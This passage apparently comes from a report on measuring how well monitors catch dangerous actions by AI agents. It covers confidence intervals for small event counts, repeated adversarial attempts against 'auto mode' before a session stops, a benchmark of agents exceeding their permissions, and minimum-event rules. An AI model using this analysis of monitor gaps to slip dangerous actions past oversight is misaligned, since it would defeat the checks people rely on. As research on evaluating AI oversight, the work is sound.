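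Auto mode stops a session after at most 20 blocks, so even an adversary who only guesses gets several chances. If auto mode had a sensitivity of 99% and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action got through before the session stopped would be up to 18%. Ending the session at the first alarm would reduce that chance to 1% at the same sensitivity.

### Reporting a small count

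Readers can work out most of the limits in this section themselves if a team publishes its counts. "Caught 43 of 52, 95% interval 70% to 91%" is more useful than "missed 17%". Readers also need to know how many separate sources the events came from and whether anyone used the events to tune the detector. A claim to have caught every case, like OpenAI's about the cases that employees reported, should also include the number of cases.

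*ScopeJudge* (2026) tests detectors for agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. Five graders labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 runs, and about 380 of the calls exceeded what the agent was allowed to do. The paper describes this as enough for stable estimates of sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error would be 3 percentage points if the 380 events were independent. But the events come from at most 100 runs, and the margin would be 6 points if each run counted as only one event. The graders also disagreed fairly often, with pairwise agreement scores between 0.50 and 0.76.

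When a decision depends on the error rate, a team should usually base it on the upper limit of the confidence interval. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) recommends this for panels of AI systems that vote on whether to approve an action, and sets the number of votes required from the upper confidence limit on the panel's errors. The measured rate is better for estimating expected harm, because an upper limit overstates the likely number of missed events.

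A team can also set a minimum number of events in advance and give no verdict if the test produces fewer. Gao did this for the AgentDojo test, which had 38 events against a minimum of 40. Gao labelled it "support-insufficient" and did not add or rerun cases to reach 40. Two more events would hardly have changed the precision. Even with 40, a measured sensitivity of 80% has an interval from 65% to 90%. The rule is useful because it prevents anyone from adjusting the minimum after seeing the results.

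Evaluators should publish their data even when they withhold a verdict. Gao published the poor results for the 38 events. A minimum number of events should be required only for favourable verdicts, because very few events can be enough to show that a detector is inadequate.

Gao chose 40 for a single study, and Anthropic gives no minimum in its account of testing auto mode. Standards for safety-critical software, which address a closely related problem, mostly do not specify how confident an assessor must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets target failure rates for several levels of safety. Bishop and colleagues found in 2011 that it gave no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system had reached its level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's 2010 edition recommends statistical testing, most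 strongly at the highest level, but acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate extreme reliability. In civil aviation, a committee drafting software guidelines in 1992 decided against numerical requirements because it did not trust the available methods to check them.

British nuclear regulators have come closer to a fixed rule, but theirs caps the claim instead of setting a minimum for the test. Their guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence. A similar cap for detectors would let a team publish a result from any number of events, provided it claimed a detection rate no higher than the lower confidence limit for that number. A team whose detector caught all ten events in its test could claim 74%.
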